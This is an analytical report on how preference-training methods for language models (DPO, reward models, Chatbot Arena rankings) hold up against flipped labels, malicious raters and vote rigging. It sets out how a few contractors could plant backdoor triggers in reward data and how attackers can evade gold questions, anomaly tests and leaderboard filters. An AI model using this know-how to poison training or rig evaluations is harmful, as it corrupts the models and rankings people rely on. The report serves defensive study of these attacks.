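
$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat L(A)+\varepsilon\,\hat L(B)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L(A)=L(A)$$

The $L(B)$ terms cancel, and on average the noisy records give the same loss as clean ones.

At $\varepsilon=\frac12$ the denominator is zero. No other formula would help, because the recorded choice is then equally likely to be A or B whatever the rater chose. Below one half the correction still works, but the developer needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons to match the accuracy of ordinary DPO on clean labels. This factor is 1.6 at a 10% flip rate, 25 at 40%, and 2,500 at 49%.

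In ordinary DPO, each record pushes the model toward the recorded winner with a strength between 0 and 1 (times $\beta$), which shrinks as the model's probability for that winner rises. The correction adds a constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to this strength, which is 0.125 at a 10% flip rate and 2 at 40%. This also strengthens the push from false records, but true records outnumber them. An earlier variant, conservative DPO, subtracts $\varepsilon$ instead, so the push reaches zero once the model gives the recorded winner a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. With the corrected loss, the push never reaches zero, so if each pair has only one record, the model can keep widening the gap between the two answers. The proofs rule this out by limiting the size of the model's parameters.

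To test the method, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. After 1,000 training steps, the reviews had an average sentiment score of 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as with clean labels. Under PPO, correcting the reward model's loss raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with $\varepsilon$ set at 10%, the corrected loss improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over its starting level by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO.

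None of these tests involved an attacker. When Fu and colleagues tried the method against deliberate poisoning in PoisonBench, it barely helped.

### When the flips share a topic

The poor result in PoisonBench is easier to understand from what the corrected loss does to a vote. If a share $q$ of the records on some pair name A, training with the corrected loss aims at the share

$$q'=\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

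When the flips are random, the formula recovers the true preference rate. If 75% of raters prefer A and random errors flip 10% of the labels, 70% of the recorded labels favor A, and the formula corrects that figure to 75%.

Now suppose an attacker flips every label on one topic that makes up 1% of the dataset and no labels elsewhere. The developer sets $\varepsilon$ to 1%, the correct average across the dataset. On the attacked topic, 25% of the records name A. The formula changes this to 24.5%, slightly further from the truth. The correction always moves a share away from 50%, so it strengthens the majority on each topic, even when malicious labels created that majority.

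Setting $\varepsilon$ to 100% for this one topic would turn 25% back into 75%, but the developer would have to know which topic the attacker had chosen. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out comparisons. If those comparisons come from the same raters, they also contain the attacker's labels, so a model that has learned the false preference will do well on them.

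### Outlier terms

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that only a few comparisons are false but don't require the errors to be random. They give each comparison $i$ its own adjustable term $\delta_i$, which can account for a strange label so that the reward model doesn't have to. If $g_i$ is the reward model's score for the recorded winner minus its score for the loser, the loss for that comparison is

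$$-\log\sigma(g_i+\delta_i)+\lambda\,|\delta_i|$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ keeps most of the terms at zero. For a given reward model, the best value is

$$\delta_i=\max\Big\{\log\tfrac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}-g_i,\;0\Big\}$$

which takes almost no extra computation.

Substituting this value back into the loss shows that the method limits each record's influence. In ordinary training, the gradient of a record's loss with respect to the score gap has magnitude $1-\sigma(g_i)$, which approaches 1 when the model's scores strongly contradict the label. The extra term caps this magnitude at $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.5$, any record whose label contradicts the model's scores has a gradient of magnitude 0.5, regardless of how large the contradiction is.

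A cap helps when false labels are rare among similar comparisons. If 75% of the records on a pair favor A, ordinary training gives a score gap of 1.1. With $\lambda=0.5$ the gap rises to 1.6, because the cap reduces the influence of the minority records. But if an attacker controls 75% of the records on that pair, the gap becomes 1.6 in the wrong direction. Outlier terms therefore have the same weakness as the corrected loss on a topic where the attacker controls most of the records.

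Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the learned rewards. With $n$ comparisons, $s$ of them corrupted, and $m$ possible combinations of prompt and answer, the error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{s+m}{n}$$

The attacker may choose which comparisons to corrupt. If the number of corrupted comparisons, $s$, grows more slowly than the dataset size, $n$, the error shrinks to zero. If a fixed share of raters is malicious, $s/n$ does not shrink, and neither does part of the error bound. The constant in the bound also grows exponentially with the largest perturbation the theorem allows.

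The theorem is also weak evidence for the outlier terms, because it sets the penalty so high that they are all zero. Raising $\delta_i$ by one unit then adds one unit to the penalty but lowers the rest of the loss by less than one. This makes the method the same as ordinary training with bounded rewards, which therefore has the same guarantee. Only experiments can show whether the terms help at the lower penalties used in practice.

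In their language-model experiments, Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two public datasets and used Claude 3 as the judge. The table gives the percentage of 800 test prompts per task on which the tuned model beat its starting point.

| Training method | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO with outlier terms | 64.1% | 62.1% |
| Filter the data, then DPO | 55.1% | 62.6% |

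In a test with unaltered labels, the method gave nonzero outlier terms to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons, and Claude agreed with those labels less often than with the others. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, the method again did better than ordinary DPO.

One of their tests with simulated robots came closer to a deliberate attack. They flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest true difference in reward, to represent gross human errors. The table shows how well one robot, HalfCheetah, performed relative to training with the true reward.

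| Share of comparisons flipped | Ordinary loss | With outlier terms |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Both methods failed at 25% corruption, even though random flips at that rate usually do little harm to a reward model's accuracy. The outlier terms made some difference but did not change the corruption rate at which training broke down.

### Filtering the data first

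A developer can also remove or repair suspicious comparisons before training. To test one such filter, Bukharin and colleagues trained a DPO model, kept only the comparisons whose recorded winner it clearly favored, and trained again. This takes twice as much computation as ordinary DPO. The filter improved results on summaries but worsened them on dialogue, probably because it also discarded useful comparisons. A similar filter had already failed against Wu and colleagues' deliberate label flips.

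Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula (2024), in *CURATRON*, use the structure of the votes instead. Imagine $n$ responses, each compared many times with every other, and a table showing how often each response beats each other one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds in every cell equal the difference between two scores:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=r_i-r_j$$

The table of $n^2$ cells therefore depends on only $n$ scores. If A beats B and B beats C by known margins, the margin between A and C follows, so a false entry will conflict with the others. The algorithm splits the observed table into a part with this simple structure and a sparse set of corrections. It makes no assumption about how large the corruptions are or whether an attacker planned them.

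The guarantee holds only if fewer than $n/(512\mu^2r)$ of any one response's comparisons are corrupted. Here $r$ is 2 for the Bradley–Terry model, and $\mu$, which measures how unevenly the structure is spread over the table, is at least 1, so the limit is at most $n/1024$. The theorem therefore allows no corrupted comparisons in lists of up to 1,024 responses, and less than 0.1% of each response's comparisons in longer lists. Nguyen and colleagues report accurate reconstruction under much heavier corruption in experiments that included language-model preference data, so the method probably tolerates more corruption than the theorem guarantees.

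The method is hard to apply to a dataset with two answers per prompt and one vote on each pair, because each prompt then has its own table with a single entry and no other entries to check it against.

A limit on the overall share of false labels can also be too weak when a method processes labels in batches. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotics method that starts with many candidate reward functions and discards those that contradict human judgments. In the basic version, a single false judgment eliminates the correct candidate. The robust version tolerates up to a fixed share of false judgments in each batch. A malicious rater who labels a whole batch can exceed that share alone, even if everyone else in a large pool is honest.

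### Guarantees for a corrupted share of a dataset

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider a stronger attacker who reads the whole dataset and then changes anything in a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons, including the answers. The developer knows $\varepsilon$ and proceeds in three steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the $1-\varepsilon$ of the comparisons that it can explain best. In practice this means fitting a model, setting aside the worst-fitting comparisons, fitting again, and repeating until the fit stops improving.
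2. Under the weaker assumptions about the data, also keep a set of other reward models that explain the data almost as well.
3. Choose the policy that does best when judged by the least favorable reward model in that set. If the data are good enough, the single fitted model is enough.

The first step resembles the filter that failed against Wu and colleagues' attack. Mandal and colleagues' reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the answers. Their filter can have a guarantee because they add an assumption about coverage, meaning how much the comparisons reveal about each feature. With poor coverage, a small share of the dataset can provide most of the evidence about one feature, and Wu and colleagues' attacker exploited this.

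The table bounds how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one in a problem with a single step, such as one prompt and one answer. The numbers $\xi$, $\rho$ and $\nu$ measure coverage, and $\ell$ is a constant of the preference curve, at least 4 for the logistic function. The bounds leave out constants and logarithms.

| Coverage assumption | Bound on the shortfall | Effect of making $\varepsilon$ 100 times smaller |
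|---|---|---|
| The comparisons vary in every direction, by at least $\xi$ | $\dfrac{1+\sqrt d}{\xi}\,\varepsilon$, or slightly more | Nearly 100 times smaller |
| They vary enough in the directions that matter for the best policy ($\rho$) | $d\,\ell\sqrt{\rho\,\varepsilon}+d^{3/4}(\rho\,\varepsilon)^{1/4}$ | About 3 times smaller |
| They also include enough behavior like the best policy's ($\nu$) | $\nu\,\ell\,d^{3/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 10 times smaller |

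With full coverage, the first step recovers the weight of every feature almost exactly. With less coverage, several different reward models remain plausible, and guarding against all of them has a significant drawback. The second result also requires on the order of $d^5/\varepsilon^3$ comparisons, which is 100 billion for ten features and 1% corruption. The third requires about 100 million if $\nu$ is 1.

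The first bound looks the most useful, but it applies only if $\xi\ge5\varepsilon$, and a model with many features can't satisfy this for long. Mandal and colleagues represent each answer by a list of features with total squared length at most 1. The squared difference between two answers is then at most 4, spread over $d$ directions, so the least varied direction gets at most $4/d$. The condition therefore requires

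$$\varepsilon\le\frac{0.8}{d}$$

With ten features, this allows up to 8% of the comparisons to be false. With the 4,096 features of Llama-2-7B, it allows at most 0.02%, and less if the data vary more in some directions than in others.

The coverage assumption also excludes backdoors, because the honest data don't vary in the direction of a secret trigger, so $\xi$ is zero. Mandal and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in a grid world and left tests on language models to future work.

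*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to several AI agents that interact, such as autonomous vehicles. Each record contains one preference for every agent. The methods seek an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its behavior alone, and the bounds limit the sum of what each of the $n$ agents could still gain that way. The bound grows almost in proportion to $n\varepsilon$ with full coverage, and as $n\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the data cover only an equilibrium and the ways one agent could depart from it. The methods behind both bounds take too much computation to use, because such an equilibrium is hard to compute even without corruption. The paper also gives a faster method for a weaker kind of equilibrium, with the same $\sqrt\varepsilon$ dependence.

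### A penalty for each false label

Mandal and colleagues start from a finished dataset, whereas Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a system that learns while it acts. In each of $K$ episodes, the system acts, a person compares the result with a fixed reference, and an attacker who sees the honest label may flip it. The attacker can flip at most $C$ labels in total, and the developer must know this limit in advance.

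A false label does the most harm when the system has little other data about that kind of behavior to outweigh it. Ni and Lai's method therefore gives less weight to comparisons of such behavior, and fixes the weight before the label arrives so that the attacker can't influence it. This limits how far one flipped label can shift the reward estimate, and $C$ flipped labels can shift it by at most $C$ times that limit.

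The theorem bounds the regret, which is the total shortfall over all episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\frac d\kappa\sqrt{\frac K\alpha}+\frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss from learning, and the second is the added loss from corruption. As before, $d$ is the number of features. The link constant $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score gaps into preference probabilities. The tail level $\alpha$ is the fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst, whose average the method maximizes, so $\alpha=1$ includes every outcome and $\alpha=0.1$ includes only the worst tenth.

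Suppose there are ten features, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha=1$. The slope of the logistic curve is then at least about 0.2, so dividing the penalty by the number of episodes gives

$$\frac{10}{0.2\times1}\cdot\frac CK=50\,\frac CK$$

The average penalty is 50 times the share of flipped labels. The shortfall can't exceed 1 per episode, so the guarantee is uninformative when more than 2% of labels are flipped. At 1% the penalty is 0.5, and learning adds another $50/\sqrt K$ after $K$ episodes, so the total falls below 1 only after 10,000 episodes. If the developer cares about the worst tenth of outcomes, the limit falls from 2% to 0.2%.

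The guarantee is empty at 2%, so the proof no longer rules out failure, but the method could still work. Ni and Lai tested the method against four attacks, three of which chose their flips deliberately, on a small artificial problem with two features and $\alpha=0.2$. With 20 flips in 6,000 episodes (0.33%), and with the system told in advance how its actions affect the environment, the method's total regret was about 2,600 to 2,700. A robust method that weighted all comparisons equally had about twice as much.

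A third method that ignored the possibility of corruption sometimes had less regret than the robust ones, because it explored less cautiously. But its uncertainty estimates became wrong. It keeps a set of plausible reward functions, and with 60 flips (1%) this set excluded the true one at some point in two of ten runs. With 80 flips (1.3%) this happened in every run. Ni and Lai did not test language models.

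Some penalty of this kind is unavoidable. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider $M$ sources of feedback that all judge every episode. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of $\omega$ over $K$ episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that no method can guarantee a regret below the larger of

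$$\sqrt{K/M}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\omega$$

With 10,000 episodes and an average deviation of one percentage point, $\omega$ is 100. Going from one source to 25 reduces the first number from 100 to 20, but $\omega$ stays at 100. The result allows every source to deviate in the same direction, so it doesn't rule out better methods for a pool with an honest majority.

Training that ignores corruption can do much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which simply pooling all the labels gives a regret on the order of $\omega\sqrt K$, up to a maximum of about $K$. In the same example, this regret is 10,000, so the system may lose nearly everything it could have gained, while their own method keeps the loss to around 1% of that amount. The damage from corruption therefore depends heavily on the training method, though no method can remove it.

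### One rater who exaggerates

Some raters misreport their preferences to make the model suit them better, rather than to damage it. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study these strategic raters in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by lying.

The paper examines a method that estimates a separate reward function for each rater and then chooses the answer with the highest average reward. Suppose one rater cares only about the first of two features and another cares only about the second. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the model gives A. Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as the other rater likes it. The two reports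 on that feature cancel, leaving A with a total of 0.5 and B with 0.75, so the model gives B. The first rater's true value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

With more raters, one liar can do far more damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which the liar exaggerates a preference about a feature that no rater cares about, including the liar. No honest report counteracts the exaggerated one, so it can determine which policy the model adopts. The average value to the raters falls almost to zero, although a nearly perfect policy was available. This is a worst case for a method that fits each rater separately. It does not show that one of 40 contractors could do as much damage to an ordinary reward model, which pools all the comparisons and gives each rater only a share of the votes.

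Complete protection also lowers the value that training can guarantee. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best possible average value, which is 2.5% for 40 raters. The proof treats training as an election. By a classic theorem about voting, a strategyproof election must either let one fixed voter decide or choose between two fixed candidates. In the first case, the winner may be worthless to everyone except that voter, and in the second, both candidates may be worthless to everyone.

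### What a median costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by accepting a small incentive to lie and restricting the problem. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature, then takes the median weight for each feature instead of the average. If four raters give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the median stays at 0.3 whatever a fifth rater reports. A rater who exaggerates can change a median only by reporting a weight on the other side of it, which moves the result away from what the rater wants.

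This argument requires that the model can adjust every feature independently of the others. Real answers don't work like that, because a more detailed answer is usually also longer. The method must also estimate the weights from a limited number of judgments, and errors in the estimates leave some room for profitable lies. With $n$ judgments per rater and good coverage, the gain from lying is at most on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$. If everyone is honest, the shortfall from the best policy is at most on the order of

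$$\sqrt{\frac dk}+k\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

The first term comes from using a median where an average would be ideal, and it shrinks with more raters. The second comes from estimating each rater's weights, and it grows with more raters. The two are equal when $n=k^3$. For 40 raters, that is 64,000 judgments each, or about 2.6 million in total. Anthropic's preference dataset, including the part held out for testing, has about 170,000 comparisons. Even with unlimited judgments, the first term is 0.5 for 40 raters and ten features. The bounds leave out constants, so these numbers show only how the bounds scale. The paper supports the method with theorems and does not test it on language models.

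A median can also ignore a large minority. If 60% of honest raters give a feature no weight and 40% give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.4 and the median is 0. The proof relies on the median getting close to the average in a large pool, which doesn't happen when opinions are this lopsided.

The guarantee against lying covers a single rater acting alone, not a group that lies together. Malicious raters who make up less than half of the pool can't move the median outside the range of honest opinions, but that range is wide on a contested feature. Suppose 60% of honest raters give a feature a weight of 1 and the other 40% give it 0. Malicious raters who all report 0 can bring the median down to 0 once they exceed one sixth of the pool, which is also the threshold in a simple majority vote.

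## How many malicious raters actual feedback pipelines could absorb

To turn a percentage of the data into a number of people, we need to know how many raters a developer uses, how evenly they share the work, and who writes the prompts. Three papers from 2022 and 2023, on OpenAI's InstructGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 2, disclose enough for rough estimates. Companies have changed their methods since, so the figures describe past practice, but they show that a small percentage of the data can be the work of only one or two people.

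### Three rater pools

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | 33,207 prompts with 4 to 9 ranked answers each | About 162,000 comparisons | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| People | About 40 contractors | About 20 people did 80% of the work | Raters from several vendors |
| Who wrote the prompts | Customers (80%) and contractors (20%) | The raters | The raters |
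| Who judged the answers | Contractors | The prompt's author | The prompt's author |
| Agreement | 72.6% between raters | About 63% with researchers | 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect |

The agreement figures measure different things. The Llama 2 figure is corrected for chance agreement and comes from evaluations in which three people rated each pair of answers on a seven-point scale.

If InstructGPT's 40 contractors did equal work, each ranked answers to about 830 prompts, or 2.5% of the total. Two malicious contractors would then reach the 5% at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor emerged, and one would be well above the 0.5% that corrupted their reward model. But to plant a trigger, a contractor also has to write prompts. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors wrote 6,623 of the reward model's prompts, which is about 166 each, or 0.5% of the total. A contractor who ranked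 the answers to their own prompts might therefore have corrupted the reward model without help.

The attack would probably have stopped there, because OpenAI ran PPO on 31,144 prompts that all came from customers, so a contractor's trigger would never have appeared among them. The supervised examples were more exposed, because contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725, or about 280 each. Sanderson and colleagues needed only 90 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor at that stage, although clean PPO then deactivated the backdoor without removing it.

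Work was less evenly divided in the Anthropic pool. Bai and colleagues gave their most important tasks to about 30 selected workers, roughly half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which paid by the task, and half from Upwork, which could pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80 to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons, or about 5.5% each, while each Upwork worker produced a little over 1%. Two malicious workers could therefore control about 11% of the group's data if they came from Mechanical Turk, but only about 2% if they came from Upwork.

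A second set of workers mainly did the red-team tasks, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, so the harmlessness data may have come from more people than the 20 who dominated the full dataset. The earlier estimate that two workers supplied 8% of the harmlessness comparisons is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

Of the comparisons Meta collected itself for Llama 2, 0.5% is about 7,100 and 5% is about 71,000. At 200 comparisons a day, one person would need 35 working days to supply the smaller number, and ten people would need the same time to supply the larger one. A dataset's size is therefore a protection only if the attacker needs to supply a certain share of it. If a fixed number is enough, as in some of the fine-tuning experiments, one person could supply a few hundred comparisons in two days.

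*Llama 2* (2023) also shows that one company's malicious raters can affect another company's models. Meta trained its safety reward model on its own safety data, all of Anthropic's harmlessness data, and some helpfulness data. A crowdworker who gave Anthropic dishonest ratings in 2022 could therefore have influenced a Meta reward model the following year without passing Meta's entrance tests.

### Extra influence through the interface

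Counting comparisons can understate what a rater controls, because some interfaces let raters do more than pick an answer. Llama 2's raters also said how much better the preferred answer was, and Meta used this to set a margin $m$ in the reward model's loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

A larger margin gives a comparison more influence on the reward model. When the two answers have equal scores, that influence is $\sigma(m)$, which is 0.5 with no margin and 0.73 with a margin of 1. A malicious rater who always claims a large difference would therefore get about 46% more influence on such pairs. Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest equally, so an attacker who always expressed strong preferences would lose no comparisons.

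Some raters could also write answers. Bai and colleagues let Upwork workers edit a response late in the project and recorded the edit as better than the original. Less than 10% of the comparisons from that phase, at most about 2,200, involved an edit. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta later added an editing step after the ranking and placed the edited answer above both model answers. Editing can improve the data, but it also gives a malicious rater much of the power of someone who injects new comparisons into a public dataset.

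Meta also labeled each answer in its safety data as safe or unsafe and excluded comparisons in which the preferred answer was unsafe and the other one safe. A backdoor attacker wants to create such comparisons, so the filter seems well suited to stopping safety attacks, but only if a second person supplies the safety labels. If the same rater supplies them, the attacker can label both answers unsafe and keep the comparison in the dataset.

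### What three votes buy

Overlap means having several people judge the same comparison. Suppose a share $m$ of the raters is malicious, the developer assigns three raters to each comparison at random, and the majority decides. If honest raters always agree, the attackers win only when they have at least two of the three votes, which happens with probability

$$3m^2(1-m)+m^3$$

At $m=5\%$, attackers decide about 0.7% of comparisons, so overlap reduces their share of outcomes by a factor of seven. Overlap works slightly better in a small pool. A malicious rater can't decide a comparison alone, so if two of 40 raters are malicious, both must be assigned to the same comparison, which happens about 0.4% of the time.

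But the benefit is much smaller when honest raters disagree, as they often do. The next table shows how often the dataset would record A as the winner if malicious raters always voted for B.

| Honest support for A | One rater, none malicious | One rater, 5% malicious | Three raters, none malicious | Three raters, 5% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| 95% | 95% | 90.3% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
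| 84% | 84% | 79.8% | 93.1% | 89.4% |
| 75% | 75% | 71.3% | 84.4% | 80.0% |
| 60% | 60% | 57.0% | 64.8% | 60.4% |

If every comparison were equally contentious, the InstructGPT contractors' agreement rate would imply that 84% of honest raters prefer A. At that level, taking a majority vote of three raters reduces the attackers' effect only from 4.2 points to 3.7. At 75% and 60%, it makes the effect larger, because a majority vote magnifies A's lead and, in these cases, the change in that lead. In every row, A still wins more often with three raters than with one, but overturning a contested preference takes the same share of malicious raters.

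Extra votes also help less in practice than the formula assumes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020), single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters agreed 77% of the time. If each vote had an independent 72% chance of agreeing, the majority would have agreed 81% of the time. Some pairs of summaries are probably hard for everyone to judge, and extra votes add little on those pairs.

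Collecting three votes per comparison also triples the cost, or leaves the developer with a third as many comparisons for the same budget. It is cheaper to collect extra votes on only a random sample of comparisons and look for raters who disagree with the others too often. The ranking theorems in the previous sections suggest that this can expose someone who lies all the time, but most of the false votes stay in the data until the developer identifies the rater.

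### Prompts judged by their author

The 0.7% figure assumes that the developer assigns raters at random. In the Anthropic and Llama 2 projects, the person who wrote a prompt also judged the answers to it, so an attacker who wrote prompts with a trigger would be the only person judging the answers to them.

Suppose 5% of the raters are malicious, every rater writes the same number of prompts, and the dataset has 42,000 comparisons, about as many as Anthropic's main harmlessness set. If the attackers put their trigger in all their prompts, 2,100 comparisons will contain it. The number of those that get a false label depends on who judges them.

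| Who judges the answers | Triggered comparisons with a false label | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's author | 2,100 | 5% |
| One rater chosen at random | 105 | 0.25% |
| The majority of three random raters | 15 | 0.04% |

Separating the two jobs therefore reduces the poison by a factor of 20, even with one rater per comparison, and adds no labeling cost. It also gives the developer about 2,000 honest judgments of triggered prompts. These train the reward model to ignore the trigger, which the attacker's design had prevented. Rando and Tramèr suggested this separation, and InstructGPT already had most of it, since 80% of its prompts came from customers who did not rank the answers.

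Prompts have to be assigned to raters at random. If raters could pick tasks from a queue, malicious raters would look for each other's prompts, which they can recognize by the trigger. Letting raters skip prompts creates a milder version of the same problem. Ouyang and colleagues sensibly told contractors to skip very unclear prompts, but a prompt with a strange phrase may look unclear. If honest raters skipped half of the triggered prompts and malicious raters skipped none, the malicious share of the votes on those prompts would rise from 5% to 9.5%.

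Separating prompt writers from raters means that raters have to guess what the writer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors' reading of a prompt could differ from what the customer meant. Separation also does nothing against attacks that need no special prompt, such as voting for longer answers.

### Tests, gold questions and caps

Most quality checks screen for careless or unskilled raters. Llama 2's raters had to pass four tests, including one with 31 questions about grading and ranking answers, on which they had to agree with Meta's team more than 26 times. *HREF* (2024), which built an evaluation set for instruction following, tested 50 people on ten easy comparisons, required nine correct answers, and recruited 16 of them. Someone guessing at random would pass that test about 1% of the time. But a malicious rater would pass as easily as anyone else by answering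 honestly until the real work began.

Companies can keep testing raters by hiding gold questions, whose answers the researchers have already agreed on, among the ordinary ones. This works well against a rater who lies constantly. In the summary project, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time, so on 21 gold questions an honest rater would miss about 6 and someone who always gave the opposite answer would miss about 15. But in the earlier example, each malicious rater lied in only 4 of 430 judgments. If 5% of the questions were gold, each would lie on 0.2 of them on average, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary disagreement. Gold questions also never contain a secret trigger, so they can't catch a rater who lies only when one appears.

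Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found gold questions hard to use even for ordinary quality control, because workers held open-ended conversations and no two people saw the same material. They tried having workers review each other's conversations, but the models kept changing, and workers who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores. Filtering by agreement would have removed some of the most useful raters. The summary project also reported that leaving out workers with low agreement rates did not help.

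Another check is whether a reward model trained on some raters can predict the choices of others. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained a reward model on four of them at a time. It predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters it had trained on. With eight people per group, one rater who reversed every judgment would noticeably lower the 69.6% figure, to about 65%, but a rater who lied about only one subject would hardly change it.

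*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that without monitoring, paid raters will save effort by answering at random, and it develops ways to measure and reward good work. It explicitly assumes that raters have no bad intentions. Paying for accuracy on checked questions encourages a lazy rater to improve, but a malicious rater can collect the same bonus while lying on unchecked questions.

Capping each person's contribution limits the damage an attacker can do, even if nobody detects the attacker. If no rater may supply more than 0.25% of the comparisons, two colluding raters can't supply more than 0.5%. But the company then needs at least 400 raters, ten times as many as InstructGPT had, and has more people to vet. Caps are easier to apply to customers' prompts, because recruiting is free. OpenAI accepted at most 200 prompts per customer, or 0.6% of the reward model's prompts, and the average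 customer supplied about five.

Caps also require identity checks, since an attacker who can open new accounts can get around any per-account limit. But identity checks don't stop someone from bribing raters who already work for the company, which Wu and colleagues list as one way into the rater pool. Each safeguard makes an attack harder in a different way, and a company can't rely on any one of them alone.

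### How many votes move Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, is the best-studied example of an open crowd of raters. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one. The site then fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes. Visitors vote without knowing which models wrote the answers, so an attacker first has to identify them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) did this with more than 95% accuracy for most models, using a simple classifier based on the words in the answers.

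They then simulated attacks on a copy of the site's records, which held about 1.7 million votes. An interaction is any prompt the attacker submits, even if the target model doesn't appear and the attacker doesn't vote.

| Change in rank | Votes the model already had | Malicious votes needed | Malicious votes relative to the model's own | Interactions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 14,514 | 557 | 3.8% | 35,000 |
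| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 3.5% | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 6.6% | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 15.6% | 24,000 |

Even the largest of these attacks amounts to less than 0.2% of all 1.7 million votes. It amounts to 6.6% of the target model's own votes, which is the better measure because votes between other models hardly matter to an attacker using this method. The attack on the lowest-ranked model required the fewest votes but the largest percentage of the model's own votes.

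Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can also use votes on matchups that don't include the target model. All the models' scores depend on each other, so a vote that lowers a rival or raises a model the target has beaten can help the target. In their simulations, 20,000 new votes raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only on matchups that included the target. The attack still gained five or six places when the site never showed the target. They report that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a model's rank.

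Adding honest votes at the same time did little to stop the attack. With 100,000 votes from other users, five times as many as the attacker cast, the target still rose eight to ten places. The new honest votes mostly confirmed the existing scores and were few compared with the 1.5 million already in the system.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing just two votes, 0.003% of the dataset it studied, moved a different version of GPT-4 into first place. In both votes, the version that gained had lost to a much weaker model. Such upsets have nearly the maximum effect on a Bradley–Terry score. An attacker usually can't delete other people's votes, so this result shows how close the top two models were more than how easy the site was to attack.

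### Defenses on an open site

The researchers behind *Exploring and Mitigating* described the attacker's cost with a simple formula. If the attack takes $N$ actions and each account may perform $k$ of them, the cost is

$$\lceil N/k\rceil\,c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{classifier}}$$

With no defenses, only the last term matters, and the researchers estimate it at $440. Login requirements raise the cost of an account, rate limits lower $k$, and puzzles that are hard for bots raise the cost of each action. If the site allowed 100 interactions per account, moving the fifth-ranked model to the top would take about 2,060 accounts. Refusing to count repeated prompts might raise the attacker's costs more, because the attacker would have to train a new classifier for each new prompt, at an estimated cost of about $2.20. If all 206,000 interactions needed a new prompt, the total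 would be about $450,000.

Looking for unusual voters was less effective. A statistical test caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking instead. The site could catch these attackers by adding a little noise to the ranking it published, but the more noise it added, the less useful the leaderboard became to everyone else. Min and colleagues found that their attackers could usually escape detection by casting about 20% of their votes normally, which reduced their gain in rank by less than 15%.

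They also tried discarding votes that contradicted the existing scores. At the strictest setting, the attack's gain fell from about ten places to six or seven. The same rule would also discard honest votes for an underrated model, so with a stricter filter, errors in the leaderboard would take longer to correct.

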